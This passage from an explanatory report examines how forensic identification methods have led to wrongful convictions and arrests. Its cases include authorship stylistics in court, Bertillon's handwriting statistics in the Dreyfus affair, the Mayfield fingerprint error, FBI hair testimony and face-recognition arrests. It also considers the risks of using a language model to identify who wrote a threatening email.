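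Selznick finds no studies showing that stylistics experts do better than laypeople, and instead cites judges, including Bassler, who thought the experts would be helpful. Selznick also counts police use of stylistics in the method's favour, but that use may prove little. According to the FBI's report in *Clifford*, the bureau used the method for leads because it did not consider stylistics a positive means of identification.

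### Computer methods in court

Chaski's own method, SynAID, measures how a writer punctuates the edges of phrases and clauses, how often they use simple and complex types of phrase, and their average word length. For two suspects, the software finds the weighted combination of these measurements that best separates their known texts, then assigns the disputed text to one of them. If the combination cannot separate the known texts well, the analyst is supposed to stop.

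She tested it on 69 texts by ten writers, pairing each writer with every other. It attributed about 80 percent of the texts correctly using punctuation alone, and 95 percent using all the features. She changed the features and statistical settings between experiments on the same texts, so the 95 percent figure may be somewhat too high. In every test, one of the two candidates had also written the text. The protocol calls for about 100 sentences or 2,000 words from each suspect, which may be more than detectives can get.

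Chaski reports that courts in Maryland (1998), the District of Columbia (2001) and Georgia (2008) let her state a conclusion about authorship without restrictions. None of the rulings was published, and no opposing expert took part. In the Maryland case, only five engineers could have written the document. Her method ruled out four. The fifth was a native speaker of Gujarati, which has no equivalents of "a" and "the", and the document contained typical mistakes with those words.

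Courts can exclude authorship testimony even when it is based on software. In a 2010 case against the medical company Fresenius, a federal judge in Texas acknowledged the impressive credentials of a professor of computational linguistics but excluded the professor's testimony, which used statistical models of word use to analyze the authorship of medical records. According to Chaski, the professor maintained that the method was 100 percent accurate but could not give an error rate or show that anyone had verified it.

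England had already seen how persuasive an untested calculation could be. Andrew Morton, a Scottish minister, promoted a method called cusum, short for "cumulative sum", which criminal courts heard in the early 1990s, mainly in disputes over whether defendants had really made the statements attributed to them. The analyst takes the sentences in order and keeps a running total of how far their lengths depart from the average:

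Cₖ = (w₁ − w̄) + (w₂ − w̄) + … + (wₖ − w̄)

Here wₖ is the number of words in sentence k, and w̄ is the average for the text. The analyst does the same for a supposedly unconscious habit, such as using words of two or three letters, and plots both lines on one chart. Lines that stay together are supposed to show a single author, and lines that separate to show that somebody else wrote part of the text.

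But long sentences usually contain more short words, so the lines tend to move together whoever wrote the text. The analyst also judged by eye whether a gap mattered, and could make it look larger or smaller by changing the scale. Although the formula was exact, nobody had established that it measured authorship. Researchers who tested the method found that the habits were not constant in one person's writing. In a test on British television, Morton could not distinguish a text by the Lord Chief Justice from one by a convicted criminal.

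Chaski and Middleton draw a similar lesson from voiceprints, which are charts of the sounds in a recording. A prestigious crime laboratory endorsed them, examiners claimed that every voice was unique, and several US courts admitted them in the 1970s. In 2003, however, a federal judge in Texas found that the technique could not reliably distinguish differences between two speakers from variation in one person's voice.

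### Handwriting and a one-sided hearing

Handwriting comparison, which helped to convict Alfred Dreyfus of treason in France in 1894, has a much longer history in court than stylistics. Still, in *Almeciga v. Center for Investigative Reporting* (2016), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan excluded the plaintiff's handwriting expert from the trial, a stricter ruling than the compromise in *Van Wyk*.

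Kelly, Domitrovich and Mohammed (2017), in *A Review of the Almegciga et al. v. Center for Investigative Reporting*, object that the judge heard only one side. The plaintiff's witness did not explain how handwriting analysis satisfies the *Daubert* factors, while the defence called a professor and lawyer who had read the field's literature and considered it baseless. Kelly and colleagues maintain that properly trained document examiners use methods that meet all five factors, and that researchers have tested examiners' work.

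If they are right, Rakoff's ruling is weaker evidence against handwriting analysis than it first appears. The rulings in favour of SynAID are also weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody called an expert to challenge it. A ruling on reliability depends on what the parties put before the judge, so a defendant who cannot afford a linguist may face testimony that another defendant would have kept out.

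### A language model as the authorship expert

Suppose a prosecutor calls an analyst who gave the depot email to Claude Fable 5.2 and got the dispatcher's name. Unlike Fitzgerald, the analyst could cite a measurement of how often the model names the right author, from Desai and colleagues. They tested it on conference reviews, though, and a judge who followed *Zajac* would probably find those too different from one short threat. The *Fresenius* ruling suggests that neither the analyst's qualifications nor the model's sophistication would make up for that difference.

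The judge would also need to know what the model relied on. Bassler would not let an expert use Van Wyk's past as evidence that he wrote the letters. An analyst cannot rule out the same problem by giving the model only the email, because the model may have learned about the dispatcher's complaints from his forum posts during training. If the model named him partly because he seemed angry enough to threaten the company, its answer would include a judgment about motive that the analyst could not remove or measure.

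The usual compromise, admitting the similarities but barring the conclusion about who wrote the text, does not suit a model very well. In Fitzgerald's case, everyone could see the similarities in the letters, and the untested part was his conclusion. With a model, researchers can test whether it names the right person, but the similarities it lists afterwards may be real without being the reasons for its answer. A fluent model could probably produce a convincing list for several of the dispatcher's colleagues. A judge who barred the name and admitted the list would be giving the jury the part with less evidence behind it. The list would be useful only if a human expert checked each feature, counted how often comparable writers use it, and looked equally hard for differences.

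## How have mistaken identifications led to wrongful convictions?

Judges who stopped authorship experts from naming a defendant were trying to avoid convicting the wrong person. In 1894, a French military court convicted the wrong man in a case about who wrote a letter. Later inquiries detailed the flaws in the evidence against him. Other inquiries did the same for the fingerprint evidence that led the FBI to jail an American, and for the hair testimony that FBI examiners gave in hundreds of trials.

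### Dreyfus: finding coincidences by looking for them

French intelligence had retrieved an unsigned letter, known as the bordereau, from a wastepaper basket at the German embassy. It listed documents about French artillery and troops. Intelligence officers decided that Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer from Alsace, had written it. Handwriting experts who compared his writing with the letter disagreed about whether he was the author. The best known of them, Alphonse Bertillon, ran the identification bureau of the Paris police and had invented a system for identifying people by their body measurements.

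Bertillon claimed that Dreyfus had forged his own handwriting. Mansuy and Mazliak explain in *Introduction au rapport de Poincaré pour le procès en cassation de Dreyfus* that this was supposed to let Dreyfus say he had been framed if the writing looked like his, and point to the differences if it did not. Bertillon therefore counted both similarities and differences as evidence against Dreyfus. This reasoning is wrong because if a similarity makes it more likely that Dreyfus wrote the letter, the lack of one must make it less likely.

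Bertillon also offered a calculation. He drew vertical lines five millimetres apart over the document and checked where 13 repeated long words began and ended. He found coincidences in 4 of these 26 places, put the chance of each at 0.2, and multiplied:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

In 1904, France's highest court asked three eminent mathematicians to review his work. Darboux, Appell and Poincaré (1904), in *Report of the Experts*, pointed out that 0.0016 is the chance of four coincidences in four places. With 26 places, the chance of at least four is much higher:

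1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] ≈ 0.79

Here P(k) is the chance of exactly k coincidences. The report put the answer at roughly 0.7, which is a little low but close enough to expose the mistake. Chance alone would produce an average of 26 × 0.2 = 5.2 coincidences, so Bertillon had found slightly fewer than the average for an innocent document.

He replied that there were really more than four coincidences and that each was less likely than 0.2. The main problem was that he chose the coincidences after noticing them, and better numbers would not have solved it. The winning number in a lottery was very unlikely beforehand, but that doesn't show that anyone rigged the draw. The mathematicians imagined a million documents. None would have the same peculiarities as the bordereau, but 900,000 would have others that an expert could find just as remarkable. An army officer, Major Corps, had used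 equally striking coincidences to support an incompatible theory of how the writer forged the letter.

The report used urns of coloured balls to explain why a coincidence does not give the probability of guilt. Suppose one urn is 90 percent white balls and another is 90 percent black. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a black ball, there is a 90 percent chance that it came from the mostly black urn. If there are ten mostly white urns and one mostly black, the chance falls to 47 percent. The mathematicians concluded that an expert could at most say how many times a finding multiplies the odds, which statisticians now call a likelihood ratio. An expert could not say even this about the handwriting, because nobody knew how often a man forging his own hand would produce such coincidences.

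Bertillon had also measured a reconstruction of the letter that contained errors of up to two millimetres. Even perfect measurements would have shown only that somebody forged the document, not that Dreyfus did.

Legal writers often cite the case as proof that mathematics can overwhelm a court. Kaye (2007) disagrees in *Revisiting 'Dreyfus'*, and the history mostly supports him. A secret dossier and fabricated evidence tainted the 1894 trial, and a senior intelligence officer announced that an "honorable person" had called Dreyfus a traitor. Nobody transcribed the closed hearing, so Bertillon's effect on the judges is uncertain. At a second court-martial in 1899, other experts showed the flaws in his system while the audience laughed, but the judges convicted Dreyfus again. The president pardoned him, and the highest court annulled the verdict in 1906. Another officer, Esterhazy, had written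 the document.

Kaye takes the Dreyfus affair as evidence that people can detect and correct statistical abuses. They did correct the statistics, but this did not help Dreyfus in 1899, because the judges still had forged documents, hearsay and their own prejudices to rely on.

### Mayfield: a close match from a large search

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how the FBI attributed one of the prints to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

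An FBI computer searched millions of fingerprints and returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them with the print from the bag and concluded on March 19 that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

The print actually came from an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, who was not in the database. A search program returns the closest prints it has, even if none is right, and a larger database is likely to contain a closer wrong one. Suppose one unrelated finger in 10 million would resemble the print this closely. A comparison with a single suspect would almost never produce such a resemblance by chance, but a search through 5 million fingers would have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one. The true rate is unknown. The Inspector General's office (OIG) called the similarity extremely unusual but found no systematic study of how often such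 similarity occurs.

Ten features in the print from the bag were arranged much like features in Mayfield's finger, and different examiners later used the same ten to identify Daoud. After finding these ten, the examiners who identified Mayfield began to see others that were not there. The OIG calls this circular reasoning because the examiners worked backwards from Mayfield's clear print and read murky marks on the bag as matching details. They eventually counted at least 15 points of agreement. Several countries, including Spain, require 12, so that threshold would not have prevented the mistake.

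The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger at all. Under FBI rules, a single difference rules out an identification unless the examiner has a valid explanation. The examiners explained the mismatch by deciding that a different finger, or even a different person, had touched the bag there, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap between that part and the rest of the print.

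The FBI examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they matched the print to him. The FBI then learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. On April 13, the Spanish police reported that the print was not his. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish police thought so, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. The OIG mainly blamed the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners, but thought that what they had learned about Mayfield also played a part. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American washing-machine advertisements.

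The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. After reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested him on May 6 as a material witness, someone a court may detain because their testimony matters to a case. On May 19, an independent expert appointed by the court agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it was Daoud's. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in jail.

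The FBI's second examiner knew that a colleague had already made an identification. The OIG found no compelling evidence that this biased him, partly because the court's expert, who had no reason to defer to the FBI, reached the same conclusion. But the court's expert was asked to review the FBI's identification and therefore also knew the first answer before looking at the prints, which weakens this argument.

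The OIG recommended that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's, and that the laboratory adopt procedures for blind verification. These measures would make circular reasoning harder, but they might not have prevented Mayfield's misidentification, because a blind examiner would still have seen ten features that really were similar.

### Hair comparison: what examiners said a match meant

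In January 1981, a jury in Washington convicted Santae Tribble of murdering John McCormick, a taxi driver. McCormick's wife had seen the killer, who wore a stocking mask, but could not identify him. A block away, a police dog found a stocking with hair inside. According to The Washington Post (2012), the rest of the prosecution's case was shaky and relied on two informants. Tribble, his relatives and his girlfriend testified that he had been asleep at his mother's apartment.

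Each description of the hair evidence was stronger than the last. An FBI examiner had compared hairs with Tribble's under a microscope and found them similar. He told the jury that they "matched in all microscopic characteristics", and that he had seen hairs from two people match only "on very rare occasions". The prosecutor went further in his closing argument, saying "There is one chance, perhaps for all we know, in 10 million" that the hair was someone else's, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Bad Hair*. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, attributes this figure to the examiner, but it seems to have come from the prosecutor.

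He had no measurement to support the figure of one in 10 million. If one person in 100 had hair that the examiner could not tell apart from the hair in the stocking, roughly 6,400 people in a city of about 640,000 would have matched. Even if such hair had been as rare as one in 10 million, treating that figure as the chance that the hair belonged to someone else would have been the prosecutor's fallacy. One juror, Susan Dankoff, recalled that the numbers made it "virtually certain that it was his hair" (Michigan Public, 2012).

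DNA tests later showed that none of the 13 hairs from the stocking belonged to Tribble. The Independent notes that one came from a dog; the rest came from three other people. Tribble had spent more than 20 years in prison before a judge declared him innocent.

His was one of three exonerations, involving three different FBI examiners, that led the government to review the bureau's hair testimony from before 2000. The NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement with the FBI, the Justice Department and the Innocence Project, gives the early results. The government had identified nearly 3,000 cases that might involve such evidence, and the FBI had reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner had testified against a defendant at trial, and the testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 (96 percent). Of the 28 examiners,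 26 had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the defendants had already been executed.

The 96 percent figure shows that nearly every examiner overstated the evidence. It doesn't show how many matches were wrong or how many defendants were innocent, because the reviewers only read transcripts to see what examiners had claimed. Such widespread overstatement suggests a problem with the field's standards more than with individuals. The National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023), a later study of exonerations, supports this, finding that most of the errors in hair testimony conformed to the standards of the time. The FBI had also taught some of the same flawed language to several hundred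 state and local examiners. A colleague who checked the testimony in 1981 might well have approved it, therefore.

### What exoneration figures show

Nobody knows how many innocent people courts have convicted, but the National Registry of Exonerations tracks those whom US authorities later cleared. It had recorded more than 3,000 exonerations by 2023, according to the National Institute of Justice. The Registry's report on 2025, which Levy (2026) quotes in *April 14*, lists 97 exonerations that year. False or misleading forensic evidence was involved in 39 of them (40 percent), compared with an updated 44 of 158 (28 percent) for 2024.

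The increase does not show that forensic science is getting worse, because the yearly numbers are small, groups of drug cases can change the percentages, and many of the convictions are old. Subramanyam Vedam, whom the Registry counts among the 39, went to prison in the 1980s after a forensic witness made mistakes about bullet wounds.

Many of these cases also had nothing to do with mistaken identity. In 31 of the 97, no crime had occurred. Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after the state accused her of taking drugs to induce an abortion. The forensic question in her case was whether there had been signs of life after birth.

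The Registry uses its forensic category when faulty or misleading evidence "contributed to the false conviction", according to its *Interpreting Registry Data*. The evidence need not have been the only cause, and the jury might have convicted without it. In the Registry's *2024 Annual Report*, perjury or false accusation appears in 72 percent of cases and official misconduct in 71 percent, which means that many cases involve both.

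The overlap is clearest in the National Institute of Justice's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* (2017), which examined 133 DNA exonerations in which forensic evidence was a factor. The table lists the other contributing factors, and a case can appear in several rows.

| Other contributing factor | Cases out of 133 |
|---|---|
| Mistaken eyewitness | 83 |
| Official misconduct | 77 |
| Perjury or false accusation | 62 |
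| False confession | 36 |
| Inadequate legal defence | 15 |
| None | 3 |

To show that bad forensic evidence causes wrongful convictions, researchers would also need to know how often it appears in cases that end correctly. Exoneration counts don't include those cases. Jon Gould and his colleagues partly filled this gap by comparing wrongful convictions with near misses, in which an innocent defendant was acquitted or had the charges dismissed. Misinterpretation of forensic evidence at trial was one of ten things they found to be associated with conviction, along with a weak defence and evidence withheld by prosecutors, and they call these factors rather than causes.

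For the 2023 study, John Morgan examined 732 cases that the Registry had placed in its forensic category and found errors related to forensic evidence in 635 of them. Fewer than half of the errors were wrong identifications or classifications, which occurred in 73 percent of bitemark examinations, 20 percent of hair comparisons and 18 percent of fingerprint comparisons. These percentages come from cases that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often the methods fail in ordinary use.

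Almost all the fingerprint errors that Morgan found involved fraud or uncertified examiners who broke basic rules. The examiners in Mayfield's case were experienced, and the OIG did not accuse them of fraud. His case would not appear in the Registry, because no court convicted him. The dispatcher's case would not appear either if a false match led only to his dismissal.

None of the exonerations in these sources involved a conviction based on stylometry. The institute's 2017 list of methods in the 133 cases includes dog scent and the pattern on a pair of jeans, but no authorship analysis. This is weak evidence that stylometry is safe, because prosecutors have rarely used it and a person wrongly convicted of writing a threat would usually have no DNA to test. The closest case is Dreyfus's, but he was convicted long before the period the Registry covers, and Bertillon's method measured the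 positions of words on paper, not habits of language.

### What a language model would change

Coincidental resemblance is more dangerous when a language model identifies a writer, because the model chooses among an unknown number of writers. The FBI's computer returned 20 candidates, and the examiner was free to reject them all. He had run searches on at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. A chatbot asked for its best guess returns one name and does not show how close the next candidate was. Detectives could reduce the risk by asking for several names and telling the model it may give none.

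Contextual bias, in which irrelevant information about a case influences an examiner's judgment, is easier to reduce. If a model receives only the depot email, the detectives' suspicions can't influence its answer. But that answer can then bias everyone else. Detectives who read the dispatcher's forum posts after hearing his name will look for similarities to the email and will probably find some. Any shared misspellings will count against him, and if there are none, someone may suggest, as Bertillon did, that he disguised his writing. An analyst could guard against this by listing the email's unusual features and deciding which differences would rule him out before anyone opens the posts.

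Overstated testimony remains a problem, and lawyers could now base it on real figures. Desai and colleagues reported that 0.3 percent of Fable 5.2's answers were both very confident and wrong. A prosecutor might tell the jury that there are therefore only three chances in 1,000 that someone other than the dispatcher wrote the email. That would be wrong, because the figure is a share of all the model's answers, including the many it gave with little confidence. Jurors might find this figure harder to question than the one in Tribble's trial, because it comes from a real study.

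Models could largely solve the problem of missing error rates, because they are easy to test. But until researchers test them on real threats, an analyst who testified about the depot email would have almost as few relevant figures as the FBI's hair examiners had.

Second opinions are now so easy to get that people who already know the first answer will probably be asked to confirm it more often. A detective could ask another model, then give an analyst the email and the dispatcher's posts and mention that two models had named the dispatcher. These would look like three independent opinions, but models trained on much of the same internet text may make the same mistake, and the analyst would know what answer to expect. It would be better to give the analyst unsigned writing by several employees without saying whom the models had named.

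Even a blind analyst would partly be judging the same resemblance again, so detectives also need other kinds of evidence. In Mayfield's case, the best warning apart from the Spanish report was that investigators had found no other link to Madrid in nearly seven weeks. If the detectives examine the dispatcher's phone, computer and movements and find no trace where they would expect a guilty man to have left one, they should treat that as evidence that the model is wrong.

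## When may police, schools or publishers act on a model's identification?

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone merely because an AI system has named him. The case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, began when someone tried to cash a fraudulent check. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, used face recognition to look for the culprit and settled on Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested and jailed Osorio, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time.

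Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio says the police department's own policy treats face recognition only as a source of leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He asked the judge, S. Chad Meredith, to dismiss the suit, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Without such a violation, officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages.

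Meredith denied Kilmer immunity at this stage, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he came to suspect Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant usually knows only what the officer chose to put in the application. If the officer writes only that the police have identified the man in the footage, the judge may assume that someone who knew him made the identification. Courts can therefore re-examine a warrant when an officer has knowingly or recklessly left out something important. They add the missing facts and ask whether there is still probable cause.

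The ruling allows the case against Kilmer to proceed but does not find him liable. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Kilmer may still show that he did more checking than Osorio alleges. The ruling does not bind other judges because it comes from a trial court. It also leaves open what would have counted as corroboration, and police in most of the other known cases had something besides the match.

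### Angela Lipps

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Face-recognition software had linked her to the suspect in a bank fraud that police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating. She spent about six months in jail before her release in December. Lipps says she had never visited North Dakota, and her bank's records showed that she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

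The arrest, the months in jail and the dismissal of the charges are established. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that the police department first denied any wrongdoing, but then-chief Dave Zibolski admitted in March 2026 that the investigation had included errors. He apologized to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Her lawyer complains that the city has never formally stated that she had no part in the fraud.

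Lipps still has to prove that the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, violated her rights, and she wants a jury to hear the case (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). The chief's admission helps her but does not decide the case, since arresting an innocent person is lawful if the officer had probable cause. The city declined to comment when she sued, and by December 2 it had asked the court to dismiss the suit (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

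Lipps's bank records helped to clear her. The bank had made them long before the marshals arrived, and people could read them without understanding face recognition.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

The best-documented of these cases began in November 2023, when a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nine months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later, and Dillon is now suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

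Most of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side. Some of it quotes police notes and the warrant application, so a court can easily check those parts. His lawyers believe the other claims, including several about image quality, but have not yet had a chance to prove them.

An officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's footage. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated images of the suspect to other agencies. Dillon's lawyers believe these images were the photographs of the screen. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office, ran the images through a face-recognition program. O'Connell's notes record the result as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

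A similarity score measures how close two faces are on the program's own scale, so a score of 93 percent does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that they belong to the same person. Dillon's lawyers believe that Walters never told O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored. The Florida police database that the sheriff's office can access held more than 38.5 million images by 2022. If one image in a million resembled the man in the footage this closely, a database of that size would contain nearly 40 such images.

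O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls O'Connell replying that he was convinced it was Dillon. A colleague of O'Connell's then showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The investigation was inactive for six months before O'Connell applied for a warrant.

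| Evidence | In the warrant application | Left out, according to Dillon |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | The "93% match" | The poor images, and the department's rule that results are only leads |
| Photo lineup | The manager picked Dillon from photographs shown one at a time | She then saw all six together, and she had been too busy to see everything the man did |
| The manager's account | She gave a description similar to the girl's | The man was a regular customer, and Dillon lived over 300 miles away |
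| License plate readers | Nothing | They recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days |
| Phone call | Nothing | His denial and his scar |

Nobody showed the girl the photographs. Dillon's lawyers believe O'Connell also never asked McDonald's who had placed the man's order. The man seems to have ordered online or through an app, which would probably have required an account with a phone number, email address or payment card.

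The Jacksonville Beach police responded that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed. That is a poor defence if the prosecutors saw only the second column of the table. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville and a defendant in the suit, said he would probably "kick you out of my office" if an officer brought him a face-recognition hit as probable cause. Yet Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes how Waters's officers botched an investigation that led to the arrest of another innocent man, a 38-year-old father who lost $45,000.

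The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the state database, told ABC News for *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) that face-recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause based on one. The office had an interest in blaming the officer because Dillon had originally sued it too, though it is not a defendant in the amended complaint.

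### When a witness agrees with the search

O'Connell had evidence besides the search result. The manager had picked Dillon's photograph without being told whom the software had named, and in the warrant application he presented her choice as agreeing with the face match. Dillon's lawyers argue that the lineup only repeated the software's mistake.

A face search returns the people in a database who look most like the person in the image, so if it returns the wrong man, he will still resemble the culprit. The police then show the witness his photograph beside five others, known as fillers. They choose fillers who look like him so that he does not stand out, but they do not match the fillers to the culprit. The innocent man is therefore likely to be the closest of the six to the face the witness remembers.

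A witness's identification is weaker evidence when police found the suspect through a face search, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from six photographs 60 percent of the time. If police suspected an innocent man because of a tip about his car, the witness might pick him only 5 percent of the time, so picking the suspect has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12. If police found an innocent man through a face search, the witness might pick him 40 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Detectives who thought there was a 20 percent chance that they had the right man should raise it to 75 percent in the first case, but only to 27 percent in the second.

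The lawyers go slightly too far in claiming that such an identification merely repeats the search result. A witness may remember the culprit's height or voice, or an expression that the camera missed, so the ratio can be above 1. But the ratio is still far below what a judge would expect from a witness who is "100% percent sure". In a brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2023, the ACLU (2024) similarly argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive.

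According to Dillon's complaint, 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States followed an incorrect face search, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. These cases show that a lineup is an unreliable way to catch a search error, but they don't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because they include only the arrests that became public.

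An officer who compares the two faces has the same problem, without even a memory of the culprit. In New Jersey in 2019, an officer agreed with a false match to Nijeer Parks. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi that police could have verified.

The depot detectives would make this mistake if they asked the dispatcher's manager whether the threatening email sounded like the dispatcher, because the manager may well notice the same resemblance that misled the model.

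### Evidence that could prove the match wrong

To judge whether a piece of evidence is independent, an investigator can ask how it would probably have turned out if the search had picked an innocent lookalike. A lineup might well have turned out the same. These usually would not:

- records of the act itself, such as the account behind a food order or the internet address from which someone sent an email
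- location records from a phone, a bank card or a plate reader
- an alibi that other people or documents can confirm
- fingerprints or DNA from the scene, if the examiner did not know about the match
- a specific physical difference, such as a scar that should be visible in the footage

None of these is decisive in every case. Plate readers miss cars, and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's, so the negative search was only moderate evidence in his favour. It mattered more because it fitted with his living 300 miles away, and because the suspect was a regular customer at the McDonald's. Someone who lived that far away was unlikely to eat there regularly, even if he might make the trip once to commit a crime.

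The police in several of these cases should have been worried by how far away the suspect lived. Officers in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Jacksonville's sheriff had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina and held him for nearly three months. Before the search, someone who lived that far away was a much less likely culprit than a local person with a similar face, though he could still have been guilty. A database that covers a whole state or country contains many more distant lookalikes than local ones, and a similarity score doesn't reflect where anyone lives.

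Evidence that starts from the crime and leads to a person is often the best, because the model's answer cannot influence it. For the depot email, the police can subpoena the sender's email provider for the account holder's name and the internet addresses used to log in. Federal law allows this without probable cause. The detectives will have a second, separate reason to suspect the dispatcher if the records lead to his home, but can stop investigating him if they lead to a former employee in another town. A careful sender may have hidden the internet address, but the detectives lose little by checking before they arrest anyone.

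### Rules that treat a match as a lead

Many police departments have a rule that a face recognition match is only a lead. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers its members a policy under which face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. Dermot Shea, a former New York police commissioner, likewise said a match is "merely a lead", not probable cause.

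Not every agency follows this principle. Tech Policy Press' *ICE's reckless reliance on facial recognition puts us all in danger* reports that US immigration officers treat a face scan as sufficient identification. According to Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, ICE has indicated that an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the facial recognition app classifies its holder as a foreigner. This reverses the usual order, in which independent evidence such as a birth certificate is used to check the scan.

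A lead-only rule can also fail where police have adopted one. The Jacksonville Beach police had such a rule when they arrested Dillon, and according to Osorio, the Florence police had one too. The Jacksonville Beach order required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search results, but it did not explain how to make that determination. An officer could reasonably conclude that a lineup was enough, or that he could compare the two faces himself.

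Detroit and Indiana forbid an arrest based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup. Detroit agreed to its rule in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. Officers had taken him from his home in front of his family because software confused him with a man in a boutique's surveillance footage. According to *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), police held Williams overnight before showing him the footage. Maryland requires additional, independently obtained evidence. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

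These rules are better than a general warning because officers can tell whether they have complied, and a judge can enforce them if the application must disclose that the case began with a search. Fan (2025) argues that courts should update the law of probable cause for arrests that rest on such database identifications. At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have gone further and banned police use of face recognition, which prevents these mistakes but also gives up useful leads.

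Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. Remote identification includes searching for a face in a database without the person's involvement. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The two-person requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027. Under Article 26, police may not rely solely on a search of recorded footage to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

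A second reviewer will catch a careless match, but two reviewers who compare only the same two faces may both accept a good lookalike, just as several fingerprint examiners wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield. Dillon's complaint cites an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional face examiners on simulated search tasks. If two reviewers each accepted a false match 30 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept it 9 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher because a close lookalike is likely to fool both. Requiring one person to check the faces and another to check where the suspect was at the time of the crime would probably prevent more wrongful arrests.

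The Act might not cover a chatbot that names the dispatcher. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so lawyers could argue that writing style qualifies. But a remote identification system compares a person's data with a reference database, and a model that answers from its training does not obviously do that. The lead-only policies in the United States generally concern faces, so a department that follows one strictly could still have no rule about identifying authors from their writing.

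### The case for using leads

Leads from face searches have helped solve serious crimes. After a gunman killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland in 2018, the suspect would not identify himself, and a fingerprint search was slow. Police learned his name by running his photograph through a state database. This was about the safest possible use, because they had already arrested him and a wrong match would not have led them to arrest someone else.

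Most searches are for a person the police have not yet found. The New York Police Department reported that in 2019 its analysts received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. These figures do not show how many of the matches were correct or helped solve a crime. The department also said it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a face match, but Dillon's complaint now lists one, the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025.

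Even an unreliable lead can be worth following if the next step is easy and harmless. Suppose a model names the right person in one of every ten threat cases. Detectives who check ten named people against email records will find one culprit, and the other nine may never know they were suspected. If the detectives arrest all ten, they will jail nine innocent people to catch the same culprit. A department therefore need not wait for a better model before using leads, provided that it controls what officers do next.

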